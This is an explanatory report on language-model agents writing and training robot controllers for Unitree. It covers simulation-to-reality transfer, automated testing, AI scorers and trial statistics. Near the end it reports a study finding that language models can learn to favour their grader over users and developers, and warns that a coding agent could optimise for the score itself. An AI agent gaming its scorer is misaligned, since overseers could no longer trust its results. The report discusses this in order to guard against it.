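*SEAR* (2026) compares seven leading language models in three roles, on 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. In the first role, the language model writes programs that do a task, then uses their successful runs as demonstrations to train another model, the VLA π0.5. In the second, the program itself is the policy that controls the robot, in place of a neural network. In the third, the language model controls the robot directly, choosing each action as the task unfolds.

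*Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software* (2026) describes precisely what an agent needs to write a controller. It receives the instruction, some successful demonstrations and a specification of what the program can observe and command. It returns a program P that computes

(aₜ, hₜ₊₁) = P(oₜ, hₜ; q)

where q is the task, oₜ is what the robot observes at time t, aₜ is the command it sends, and h is a small memory, for instance of whether the hand already holds the object. The agent revises the program after one set of runs, chooses between versions on a second set and tests the final version on a third. Once the program is finished, it runs without the language model, so the model's speed no longer matters.

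*Flip Anything with Agentic Robotics Self-Learning* (2026) applies the idea to turning over 24 objects with a pair of robot arms. Claude Fable 5.1 writes the program, tests it in simulation and reads the record of failures, such as a grip the arm could not reach or an object lost while passing from one hand to the other. It then edits the part of the program responsible. An engineer can read such a program and see why the robot let go, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

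*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) also points out that a rewritten controller can be tested in one attempt at the task, whereas Eureka has to train a policy from scratch to test a new reward. The drawback is lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. There is good reason to accept this tradeoff in a loop that tests on physical robots, at least for handling objects.

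Detailed records and a memory of past solutions seem to help a great deal. ASPIRE, a system cited in a survey by Li and colleagues, succeeded in 14% of a set of altered simulated tasks without either. It reached 62% once it could inspect images from before and after each command and reuse repairs from earlier tasks. Searching over many versions of the program added another 10 percentage points. These results offer some support for giving Unitree's agent its own skill library.

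### Project Fetch: connecting to the robot

Before any of this code can move a physical robot, someone has to connect a computer to the robot, read its sensors and send it commands. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much a language model helps with that work. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Each team had a day to get a Unitree Go2 robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own program and finally without human control.

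The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its advantage was largest in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team believed incorrect information online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. The team without Claude was faster at some later steps, including writing the program to steer the robot. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

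The experiment involved only two teams and lasted one day, so it gives little information about the exact size of the effect. The team with Claude made two mistakes, and both times the program did what the team had asked. The team trained its detector on a green ball, and the robot was at first unable to find the ball on green artificial grass. The team also told the robot to walk at 1 metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot.

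Ten months later Anthropic repeated the programming tasks without the teams (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved its commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, it took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on average. The team that used Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team that used Claude.

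Claude still couldn't complete the last step, because it could place the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but not with enough control to bring it back. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the full task, so the robot was capable of it. Ilie and colleagues also note that none of the tasks involved developing the policy that moves the legs, which came with the robot. Their result is therefore good evidence that an agent can connect the steps of Unitree's loop, but it doesn't show whether an agent can train a robot to walk better.

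### When the model drives the robot

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models at both kinds of work on Unitree's robots. In simulation, the models had to make a Go2 and a G1 humanoid stand up or balance by commanding the joints directly, writing a controller or training a policy. Several models wrote programs that balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds, the length of the test. None got the G1 to stand up from the floor by any method.

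In the training tests, a model wrote the reward, the neural network and the training schedule, with a four-hour limit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies. On simpler problems, such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did better by writing a controller than by training one, because training requires many choices that depend on one another. The set-up simulated only 32 robots at a time by default, whereas Seo and colleagues used thousands to teach a G1 to walk. The failures with the G1 may therefore be partly due to the set-up. The models tested are also older than the ones Unitree now uses.

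A more basic problem with direct control is speed. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 decisions per second, while the models made one every few seconds. The team paused the simulator between decisions, which is impossible with a falling physical robot. A language model can still direct a robot if a trained policy controls the legs, and with that arrangement the newer models navigated simple simulated courses.

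Robot arms are easier to control, since an arm on a table can stop and wait, but the best language model still completed only 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks when it chose every movement. The success rate rose greatly when a VLA proposed the movements and the language model could accept or change them. The pair still did worse than the VLA alone, because the language model overruled good proposals. On three new tasks that the VLA could not do at all, the strongest language models had some successes.

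Unitree's trials with GPT-6 Astra belong to this kind of work. According to 邱, Wang told the October conference that a robot had painted a picture from prompts, without a program written for painting, changing its paint and washing its brushes as it went. In another trial, a robot recognised a Go board and placed stones on it accurately. Wang stressed that both involved "zero training". China Daily reported that he had told an industry fair earlier that month that Unitree was trying the model on all kinds of robots and that the results were "actually very good".

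These demonstrations are impressive if they went as described, especially the brush-washing, which requires a robot to notice what the task needs beyond what the prompt mentions. But 邱 doesn't report the number of attempts, the success rate or the time per stone. "Zero training" also means only that there was no training for the task. The robots presumably relied on existing controllers to turn the model's decisions into joint movements, as they did in Berman and colleagues' more successful tests. Painting and placing stones suit a slow model because the canvas and board don't move while it computes the next action.

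Wang described a similar limit. He said that large models now handle planning and navigation fairly well but still make mistakes when the robot uses its hands, especially when assembling precision parts. Much as he did in August, he explained that the models are poor at correcting errors during a movement.

A model that writes training code does not have to react that quickly, because the policy it trains will react instead. ENPIRE's agents used this approach to achieve near-perfect pin insertion, which requires the kind of correction Wang described. They had fixed arms, a single task and a reliable test of success. Unitree would have to provide equivalents of all three for a humanoid walking in an unfamiliar room.

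## Training in simulation and moving to the physical robot

The coding agent's training code has to run in a simulator, and Unitree has several to choose from. It publishes its own, based on the physics program MuJoCo, along with reinforcement learning code for its robots. Nvidia also includes its simulation software in a research package built around the H2, according to China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026).

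### Thousands of robots, one policy

A simulator works in steps of a few thousandths of a second, computing how a robot's body moves when its motors turn the joints. One graphics card can do this for thousands of virtual robots at once. They all run the same policy in different situations. One may be crossing rough ground while another recovers from a push. After a short time, the training program combines their data, adjusts the policy to make the better-scoring actions more likely, and loads the new version onto every robot.

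*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) trains a G1 to walk with less energy. The training runs 1,024 simulated robots that each make 50 decisions a second, and it updates the policy 15,000 times, for 368.6 million decisions in total. Each robot moves for about half a second between updates. A single physical robot would have to walk for 85 days without a break to collect the same experience.

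The computing takes far less time than that. Seo and colleagues trained a G1 walking policy in 15 minutes, among the shortest times for that robot, partly because their method keeps reusing old experience that the standard method discards after each update. Copying a long human movement takes more computing. For a dance of over two minutes, which a physical G1 then performed, they used four larger graphics cards and 16,384 simulated robots. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) used only one consumer card and 5,680 simulated robots. Its policy trained on about three and a half hours of recorded human motion and could also follow movements not in the recordings.

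At 15 minutes a run, one graphics card could train 96 walking policies in a day. A search the size of Eureka's, with 80 training runs, would take 20 hours, and electricity would be the only expense for most failed runs.

*STRIDE* (2026) suggests how difficult the same learning would be on a physical robot, although it trains in a simulator, with one robot at a time. The simulated G1 learned to walk from only 13 minutes of experience, but it fell an average of 443 times during training. If someone needed a minute to pick up a physical robot and check it after each fall, this would take more than seven hours in total, assuming no fall broke the robot.

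### What the simulator gets wrong

The sim-to-real gap is a difference in results. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, call it the performance gap and define it as

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the total reward that the policy π can expect. They distinguish it from the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and the real world that causes it. A simulator does not have to be perfect for a policy to transfer, because the policy may tolerate the differences. But training can also find movements that earn a high score only because of a mistake in the simulator, and these fail on a physical robot.

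Friction in the joints and under the feet is one source of error, because it is hard to measure and changes as parts wear. Motors are another, because in most simulators they produce the commanded force at once, whereas real motors lag. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) estimated a delay of 7.5 milliseconds on two four-legged robots. On the G1 in *From Language to Locomotion* (2025), the policy issued a command every 20 milliseconds, and each took 18 to 30 milliseconds to send. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 9 to 15 millimetres during that delay.

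A motor also has to move its own rotor and any rods that connect it to the joint. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) measured this on a leg driven through rods, where counting both raised the inertia at one joint, its resistance to being sped up, by 76.5%. A simulator that leaves them out trains the policy on a leg that is much too easy to swing. The battery's voltage also drops under load, which leaves the motors with less force available, usually when the robot needs it most.

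Contact is harder to compute than any of these. When fingers close on a bottle, the surfaces deform and may stick, slip and separate in quick succession. To save time, simulators reduce this to a few contact points with a simplified rule for friction. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a simulated grasp may therefore be unstable when a real one would hold, or the reverse.

Sensors also introduce errors. Cameras distort the image, depth sensors miss the edges of objects, and gyroscopes drift. Many simulators model these errors as random noise of a fixed size. But real sensor errors depend on temperature, lighting and the robot's movement, and successive errors tend to be similar, so a policy cannot remove them by averaging its readings.

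Some differences between the simulation and the physical robot come from the software. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies for a robot arm in simulation and found that some of the simulator's default calculations differed subtly from those on the real arm. For example, the simulator computed the motion of each arm segment at its centre of mass. Running the same controller with the same settings in both places fixed the mismatch. A coding agent could easily make this kind of mistake because the program runs without errors and the simulated scores look fine.

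### Randomising the simulator or measuring the robot

One remedy is domain randomisation, which gives each virtual robot its own physical properties. DrEureka used it on a robot dog. In *SafeGuard ASF*, the friction coefficient ranges from 0.5 to 1.25, the mass of the robot's body varies by 15% in either direction and the strength of its motors by 10%. The policy is then trained to maximise the average reward across all these versions.

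Seo and colleagues also vary the delay, the centre of mass and the settings of the motor controller. They found this made the robot's behaviour steadier on hardware, even for copied human movements, where earlier work had kept randomisation to a minimum. But a policy that has to work on both slippery and grippy floors may take short, careful steps on all of them, which is a drawback for a company that wants its robots to do backflips. Randomising over wider ranges also slows training.

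The alternative is to find out what the robot is actually like. In system identification, engineers send the robot a fixed series of commands and record how its joints move. They then run the same commands in the simulator and search for the physical properties θ that minimise

Σₜ ‖q_real(t) − q_sim(t; θ)‖²

where q is the set of joint angles at time t. *Emergent Dexterity* fitted the arm's friction, rotor inertia and motor delay in this way. Afterwards the simulated joints followed the real ones with a typical error of less than 2 degrees.

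Until recently, accurate motor models usually required a test stand and force sensors, but a loop that runs without much human help needs a simpler method. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) fits a motor model using only a robot's existing joint sensors. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) estimated 60 motor and joint properties of the Booster K1 humanoid from its onboard sensors. The fitted simulator predicted new recordings better than the original, but the method could not estimate the body's mass distribution without external cameras tracking the robot.

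System identification can only correct the properties it is set up to estimate. If the simulator doesn't model a bending leg or a loose gear, the search will compensate by distorting another property, such as friction, and the adjusted values may be wrong for a different movement.

### ASAP: learning the simulator's errors

*ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the simulator's physics unchanged and trains a second neural network to alter the commands sent to the simulator.

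The team first trained policies in simulation to copy movements from videos of people. It then ran them on a physical G1 and recorded the robot's joints and its position in the room, using a motion-capture system. When the team replayed the recorded commands in the simulator, the virtual robot gradually drifted away from the recording. The second network learned, by reinforcement learning, to add a correction Δa to each command a so that

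f(s, a + Δa) ≈ s′

where s is the robot's recorded state, f is the simulator and s′ is the state that the physical robot reached next. Large corrections lost points. The team then froze this network, continued training the original policy in the corrected simulator, and loaded the policy onto the robot without the correction.

Suppose the simulator overestimates the strength of the leg motors, so the virtual robot can make a jump that the physical one cannot. The network learns to weaken the leg commands until the virtual robot also fails to make the jump. The policy can then be trained to jump with the strength the physical robot has.

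Gao and colleagues first tested the method with a second simulator in place of the real world. The correction made no difference a quarter of a second into a replay, but after one second it reduced the average error in the position of the body parts from 81 millimetres to 38. System identification reduced the error only to 78 millimetres, but it could adjust only the mass and balance of the robot's base and the settings of its joint controllers. A version that included friction and delay might have done better.

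On the physical G1, the average position error in a kick fell from 61 to 50 millimetres. In a basketball celebration that was not among the recordings, it fell from 159 to 112 millimetres. The improvement on a new movement suggests that the network learned something about the robot and not just about the kick, but the physical comparison covers only these two movements.

Collecting the data also damaged the robots. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recordings, but the motors overheated and two G1s broke. The team settled for 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints, where the G1 has a linkage that simulators represent badly. Unitree makes the G1 and could afford to break more of them, but even thousands of robots might not help much with this problem. In a simulated test, ten times as much data made the final policy less than 1% more accurate.

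*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) instead adds a controller that makes each physical motor respond like the simulated one, so the policy needs no correction. A humanoid walked forward steadily with a policy trained this way. The method may appeal to a company that designs its own motors, but it does not address differences between simulated and real contact or cameras.

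### Why walking transfers better than handling

With these methods, walking and dancing now transfer well. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026), a policy trained in simulation controlled a G1 without further training on the robot. The robot walked, crouched and danced, and it kept its balance while people pushed and dragged it. It could also squat on a soft mattress, which was not part of the training, but walking stably there would have needed extra training.

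Several things make movement easier to train in simulation and transfer to a physical robot. The simulator only has to model a floor and one robot, which engineers can measure. The policy can rely mainly on joint and rotation sensors, which are easier to simulate than a camera. The robot can also often recover from a poor step because it takes another within a second.

Handling objects lacks all three. Every object has its own weight, surface and stiffness, and most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, so they model a shirt or a bag of rice poorly. The policy also usually needs a camera to find the object. Aljalbout and colleagues report that depth images transfer better than colour ones because realistic light and surfaces are hard to simulate. A slip at the wrong moment can end the attempt. ENPIRE's block-sliding task, which was much harder on physical arms than in simulation, illustrates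 how much contact can matter even with a single rigid block.

The newest results show that the contrast is no longer absolute. The policies in *Emergent Dexterity*, trained in simulation, could put a peg into a hole on the real arm, a task that consists almost entirely of contact. The transfer worked only with an accurate model of the arm's motors. This suggests that careful measurement can solve the problem of handling rigid parts of known shape. The success does not extend to cloth, food or the contents of an unfamiliar cupboard, because there is no model to measure against.

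Wang described Unitree's factory trials in a March 2026 talk, reported in ITBear科技资讯's *王兴兴GTC最新演讲* (2026) ("Wang Xingxing's latest GTC speech"). He said a trained robot could pick up a single part, or do a simple job with one or two parts, almost 100% of the time. It succeeded much less often at assembling a joint module, which has many parts and takes many steps.

### The last few millimetres

Wang blames such failures on small errors at the end of a movement, which he attributes to a mismatch between AI models and physical robots. According to the Beijing news site Qianlong, he said in October that the mismatch affects both input, where sensor measurements differ from the true state of the world, and output, where the robot's movement differs from the command.

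Both errors are large enough to matter. The G1's hand can move a centimetre during the delay alone. Even after ASAP's correction, the robot's body parts were on average 5 centimetres out of position during a kick. The kick still works, but a hand that far off would miss the bottle. Delayed actions also halved the success of VLAs in *LIBERO-MOR*.

Precise work is possible despite these errors. A 2-degree error in a joint shifts a gripper half a metre from that joint by about 17 millimetres, which is far too much for inserting a peg. The arm in *Emergent Dexterity* still inserted one, presumably because its policy kept adjusting as the peg approached the hole. ENPIRE's arms put pins into 4-millimetre holes. Moving exactly as commanded matters less than noticing and correcting the remaining error, which Wang himself says current models do badly.

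The mismatch is a weaker explanation for the problem Wang considers most important, the drop in success when the room or object changes. A robot has the same motors and delay in every room, so if those errors were decisive, it would also fail in the familiar room, where Wang says success can approach 100%. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Unitree's model did much worse once the camera had moved, even in simulation, where there are no physical motors. The model had apparently learned to reach for objects as seen from one position. This is, in a sense, a mismatch in the input, but better motors and a more accurate simulator would not remove it. The policy would have to train with more views, rooms and objects.

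Small failure rates also add up over a long task. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A robot that looks reliable at every step therefore fails at the whole job four times in ten. To reach Wang's goal of completing 80% of such jobs, it would need to succeed at each step about 97.8% of the time.

In practice, steps are rarely independent. A badly aimed camera might spoil several steps of the same attempt. The failures would then cluster in fewer attempts, and more attempts would succeed from start to finish. Retrying raises the overall success rate much more. If the robot notices every failure and can retry each failed step once with the same odds, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole job about 97.5%. As with ENPIRE's retries, this only works for mistakes the robot can undo.

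### Unitree's whole-body control model

邱 reports that Unitree began using pretrained reinforcement learning in 2025 and developed its own whole-body control model, which lets it train different movements in batches and reduces the need to train every skill separately. With pretraining, the model first learns a broad range of movement, and engineers then build particular skills on top of it.

In March, Wang explained how Unitree had prepared its kung fu performance for China's Spring Festival television gala. The robots used one pretrained model for the whole body instead of a separate policy for each movement. The model could stop a robot in the middle of a routine, hold it steady and switch to another movement. Many of the older single-movement policies could not do this, and a robot that stopped halfway might fall. Wang said the model also made it easier to combine complex movements and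 to use them on different robots.

He considers the core problems of whole-body reinforcement learning largely solved, although slippery floors and movements with strong sideways forces still cause trouble. He is less satisfied with how developers often throw away their training data once a policy works and start again for the next movement. He wants to feed the data into one model that keeps improving.

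Neither 邱 nor ITBear gives the model's size, its training data or a measured success rate in their accounts of these talks, but published research makes the description plausible. *BFM-Zero* trained a single model that can make a physical G1 copy a movement, reach a given pose or pursue a new reward without retraining. *Towards Brigding the Gap Between Large-scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* pretrains a humanoid policy in large simulations and then adapts it with much less data.

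Unitree's engineers could give the coding agent such a model as one of its tools. The agent would then request a movement instead of inventing a reward for it, and the robot would be less likely to fall when an experiment failed. Wang has not said whether the loop would use the model this way, and better control of the body would not by itself enable a robot to locate the bottle.

### Telling a simulator error from a bad policy

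Suppose the loop has trained a G1 to carry a box, but the physical robot drops it halfway between the tables. As Wang describes it, the coding agent then receives a score. A low score shows a performance gap but not its cause. If the simulator's friction value is wrong, the agent could repeatedly rewrite a good reward function without improving the robot's performance.

To find the cause, the loop would need a full record of the attempt. For the robot, this would include each command, when it was sent and when the motors responded, along with joint angles, motor currents and temperatures, battery voltage, body rotation and camera images. The box should be tracked too, ideally by a camera that is not on the robot. The record should also identify the exact versions of the policy, controller and simulator settings, as well as the individual robot, since two G1s with different wear may behave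 differently.

The system could then replay the recorded commands in the simulator, as Gao and colleagues did, to check whether the virtual robot and box move like the real ones. It could also let the policy control the virtual robot from the same starting position, responding to simulated sensor readings.

| Replayed commands | Policy in the simulator | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the real movement | Drops the box | The policy |
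| Reproduce the real movement | Carries the box | Sensors, camera images or chance |
| Drift away from the real movement | Carries the box | The simulator's physics |
| Drift away from the real movement | Drops the box | Unclear until the simulator is corrected |

If the sensors seem to be the cause, the system can run the policy on both the recorded camera images and simulated images of the same scene. A large difference between the resulting commands would show that the policy depends on something the simulator draws incorrectly.

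Replaying a long recording in the simulator can mislead, because small errors grow. In ASAP's test, the uncorrected simulator was off by about 20 millimetres after a quarter of a second and about 80 after a full second. It is better to replay short pieces, each starting from the robot's recorded state. The physical robot should also repeat the same commands several times, because if its own attempts differ by a centimetre, a simulator that is a centimetre off is not necessarily wrong.

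With 60 properties to adjust, the agent can find values that make the simulator reproduce almost any single failure, including one caused by the policy. Some recordings should therefore be withheld from the agent and used to test the corrected simulator, which should be trusted only if it also predicts the movements in those recordings.

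## Testing and scoring on physical robots

A policy that works in simulation then has to run on a physical robot. For the box-carrying task, that means checking the new code, keeping the robot's force and speed within limits, putting the box back on the first table, running the trial, deciding whether it succeeded and keeping the better version. Research teams have automated nearly all of these steps for robot arms on tables. People still set the limits, supply examples of success and failure, and step in when a reset fails. A walking humanoid would need human help more often because it can fall.

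### Limits that the agent cannot change

The easiest check is to run the agent's program in the simulator, through the same interface the robot uses. The system can reject a program that crashes or that tells a joint to turn further than it can. Some faulty programs will pass, so the system should also have a safeguard between the program and the motors, in software the agent can't edit. For example, if no joint may turn faster than 2 radians per second and commands arrive every 20 milliseconds, the safeguard would refuse any command that moves a joint's target by more than 0.04 radians.

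In ENPIRE, Xiao and colleagues restricted where their robot arms could go and how they could move. If an arm crossed a limit, the attempt counted as a failure and the station reset the scene. They also capped the grippers' closing force, so a misaligned pin made the arm stall instead of breaking something. With these limits in place, they let the coding agents run commands without asking permission for each one and gave them unrestricted internet access. Ilie and colleagues instead had a researcher approve Claude's commands.

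A robot arm on a table can stop when something goes wrong, but a humanoid may fall over if it freezes mid-step, and it collapses if it loses power. Its safeguard therefore needs a controller that can take over and bring the robot to a stable stance. Unitree's whole-body model might be able to do this. A harness hanging from a frame would be a sensible addition for the first trials of a new version.

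### Putting the box back

Resetting the scene by hand is slow. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, a person arranges the scene until the live camera image almost exactly matches a stored one, then presses a key to start the policy. The policy has 90 seconds, and the person records success or failure. Testing OpenVLA, a well-known VLA, against its rivals took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of such work, according to *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025).

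AutoEval is a test station that runs day and night. After each trial, an AI model classifies the result as a success or failure from the final camera image. A second policy, trained to undo the task, then returns the scene to its starting state, for instance by closing a drawer the robot opened. Another model checks the reset, and the policy repeats it if necessary. If several resets fail, or a motor won't restart, the system messages a person on call.

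The reset policy learned from about 100 demonstrations, which took less than two hours to record. Setting up a new task took one to three hours of human work in total. One station ran about 850 trials in 24 hours and needed human help three times. All the tasks were on tabletops, and Zhou and colleagues expect mobile robots to be harder because the reset has to work across a whole room and the cameras may not capture everything that matters.

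More recent systems extend the idea. *RADAR* (2026) combines automatic resets with an AI check after each part of a task, and records how reliable each skill has been. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) removes the reset altogether. It looks at the table as the last attempt left it, makes up a task that suits the objects there, and writes yes-or-no questions for scoring. Acrylic barriers keep the objects within reach. Each station ran 23 trials an hour, compared with 14.8 when people reset the table and scored the trials, and human work per 100 trials fell from four hours to five minutes.

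Box-carrying suits this approach as long as it goes well. After the robot carries the box to the second table, it can carry it back as its next task. If it drops the box, it has to pick it up from the floor, which is a different and harder skill. A clumsy policy would also keep starting from worse positions than a careful one. Sandhu and colleagues partly correct for this by comparing attempts of similar difficulty, but they recommend tests with controlled starting positions for the final decision.

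### Judging success from camera images

In November, Wang said that AI would score how completely the robot performed an action and how often it succeeded at the task, according to 马 (2026) in *王兴兴预测未来五大核心资源*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Published systems mostly score with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. AutoEval's version answers a question such as "Is the drawer open?" The team adapted it to each task with about 1,000 example images, collected in less than ten minutes.

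To see whether the station could replace human testers, Zhou and colleagues ran six policies on five tasks, with 50 trials for each combination, and had people run the same tests. The two sets of success rates had an average correlation of 0.942, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. This is good evidence that the station can rank policies, but weaker evidence that its success rates are accurate, because a scorer that added ten points to every policy would still have a correlation of 1. A close check of 50 trials found that the station had wrongly recorded three successes, which the team traced to failed resets.

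Human judges remain the reference standard, and they can also vary the tests. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and tasks. They ran two policies in turn from nearly the same starting position, without knowing which was which. They gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained why. The 612 comparisons produced a ranking of seven policies that was more accurate than one from conventional tests at a single site. Engineers who know which version is new may judge it too kindly, and Unitree could easily guard against this by copying the blind comparison.

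ScaleEvals' AI grader agreed with people on 90.7% of 1,454 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the marker. However, the other accuracy figures that Sandhu and colleagues report imply that people answered yes to only about 18% of the questions, so a grader that always answered no would have agreed with people about 82% of the time. When the AI grader answered yes, people agreed only two-thirds of the time. It rarely missed a real success, but it answered yes to about one in ten of the questions to which people answered no.

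When people corrected the grader's errors, the ranking of the five policies in the study stayed the same. But those policies differed widely, with average task progress ranging from 15.5% to 38.5%. Unitree's loop would often have to compare versions that differ by a few percentage points, and errors of this size could change their ranking.

Some scoring mistakes are obvious to a person. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and two out of five to a robot that had pulled a drawer open as instructed.

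One remedy is to have the model judge each attempt several times. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which scores simulated attempts, uses the majority of five judgements. If each judgement had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But the judgements are hardly independent, because the same model makes all five from the same images. If the robot's arm hides the gap between the box and the table, all five may be wrong.

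Better measurements help more. Xiao and colleagues' scorer uses two camera views to check whether a zip tie is fastened, and for pin insertion it also uses the gripper's height and an estimate of the force on the gripper. For the box, a scale under the second table might work better than any vision-language model, because it would show the full weight only after both hands had let go. A camera would then only have to check that the box was upright. Fewer such measurements are available for tidying a room.

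### How training exploits a faulty scorer

A scorer's mistakes do more damage in a loop than in a single test, because the loop searches for whatever scores well. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) documented this on a physical robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The team trained policies in simulation, rewarding some with scores from Robometer, a published AI model that scores videos of robots, and others based on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. The team then ran the policies on the physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

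| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, but opened another drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer's scores nearly tripled the wrong-drawer failures. Success also rose, so an engineer who watched only the success rate would have missed the problem. Testing Robometer beforehand might not have revealed it either. In simulation, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures were attempts in which the robot made little progress, and these are easy to score.

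The mathematics explains why a wrong action can spread even if it scores lower than the right one. This kind of training usually penalises a policy for moving too far from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an outcome x is

p′(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where p(x) is its old probability, r(x) is its score, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. Suppose β is 0.5 and the scorer gives these invented but plausible scores:

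| Outcome | Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right drawer | 0.60 | 17% | 28% |
| Opens the wrong drawer | 0.55 | 14% | 21% |
| Fails in another way | 0.20 | 69% | 51% |

Both kinds of opening become more common because they replace attempts that score 0.20. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, which of three block arrangements would cause trouble in a stacking task. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two.

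To fix this, they scored each simulated attempt again after redrawing the images with all the other objects back in their original places, so the robot got no credit for moving them. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and the right one in 18.3%. A simulator can redraw a scene easily, but to do the same with video of a physical test, the loop would need an image-editing step, which could introduce errors.

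Other scorers fail more completely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model gave high scores to a policy that was learning to assemble a nut but never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini provide the only reward, they fail mainly by giving high scores to policies that don't complete the task.

Unitree's loop could have the same problem even if it never trained a policy directly on an AI model's scores, because it keeps the versions that do well, according to Wang's September account. If a version gets a mistakenly high score because of a camera angle, the next versions inherit whatever caused the mistake. The coding agent might also start optimizing for the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can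 teach language models to favor their grader over users and developers.

The agent should therefore be unable to edit the scorer, a rule that Xiao and colleagues enforce. People should also watch a random sample of the high-scoring attempts, particularly from the version the loop is about to keep. They should look for harm that the score doesn't measure, such as a second object on the floor.

### How many trials a comparison needs

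Even with a perfect scorer, a small test says little about how good a policy is. Suppose a new version carries the box successfully in 16 of 20 trials, the number of trials in *HITCH*. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, it runs from about 58% to 92%. The policy could fail two times in five or fewer than one in ten.

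Comparing two versions is harder still. If their true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials that each version needs is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing an 80% success rate from 85% takes about 900 trials per version, while distinguishing 80% from 95% takes about 72. These numbers of trials give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding one when the versions are equally good.

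Many published comparisons use fewer trials. In Li and colleagues' box-carrying test, with 30 attempts per policy, even the gap between 73% and 50% is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials per condition, and their estimates of the differences still have margins of error of about 10 percentage points. *R2S-Eval* (2026) points out that repeated tests on physical robots can rank the same policies differently, which is unsurprising with so few trials.

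Picking the best of many versions makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent writes 50 versions that all truly succeed 80% of the time, and each gets 20 trials. The chance that a particular version succeeds at least 19 times is

0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.8¹⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 0.069

and the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.069)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.97

The top-scoring version will therefore almost certainly score at least 95%, and there is a 44% chance that at least one version has a perfect record. A loop that used these scores without correction would record a 15-point improvement when nothing had improved, then build the next round on a version it had picked by luck.

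The winner has to be retested, and only the new trials should count. Combining them with the original 20 would keep some of the luck from those first trials in the score. The loop can drop the clear failures after 20 trials and use most of its robot time on the leaders, so it doesn't need to run 900 trials on all 50 versions.

Stopping at a good moment has a similar effect. Xiao and colleagues told their agents to aim for 50 successes in a row. A policy that truly succeeds 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of doing this in any one set of 50 attempts, and a better than even chance of doing it at least once in ten separate sets.

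The order of the tests also matters. Zhou and colleagues tested one policy in nine consecutive rounds of 50 trials. The first seven results stayed within about 10 percentage points of each other, but after roughly eight hours the motors overheated and the success rate dropped. If a loop had tested its newest version last, the overheating would have made that version look worse than it was. The team now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours. Alternating between versions throughout the day would also make the comparison fairer.

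### What 10,000 robots would and would not solve

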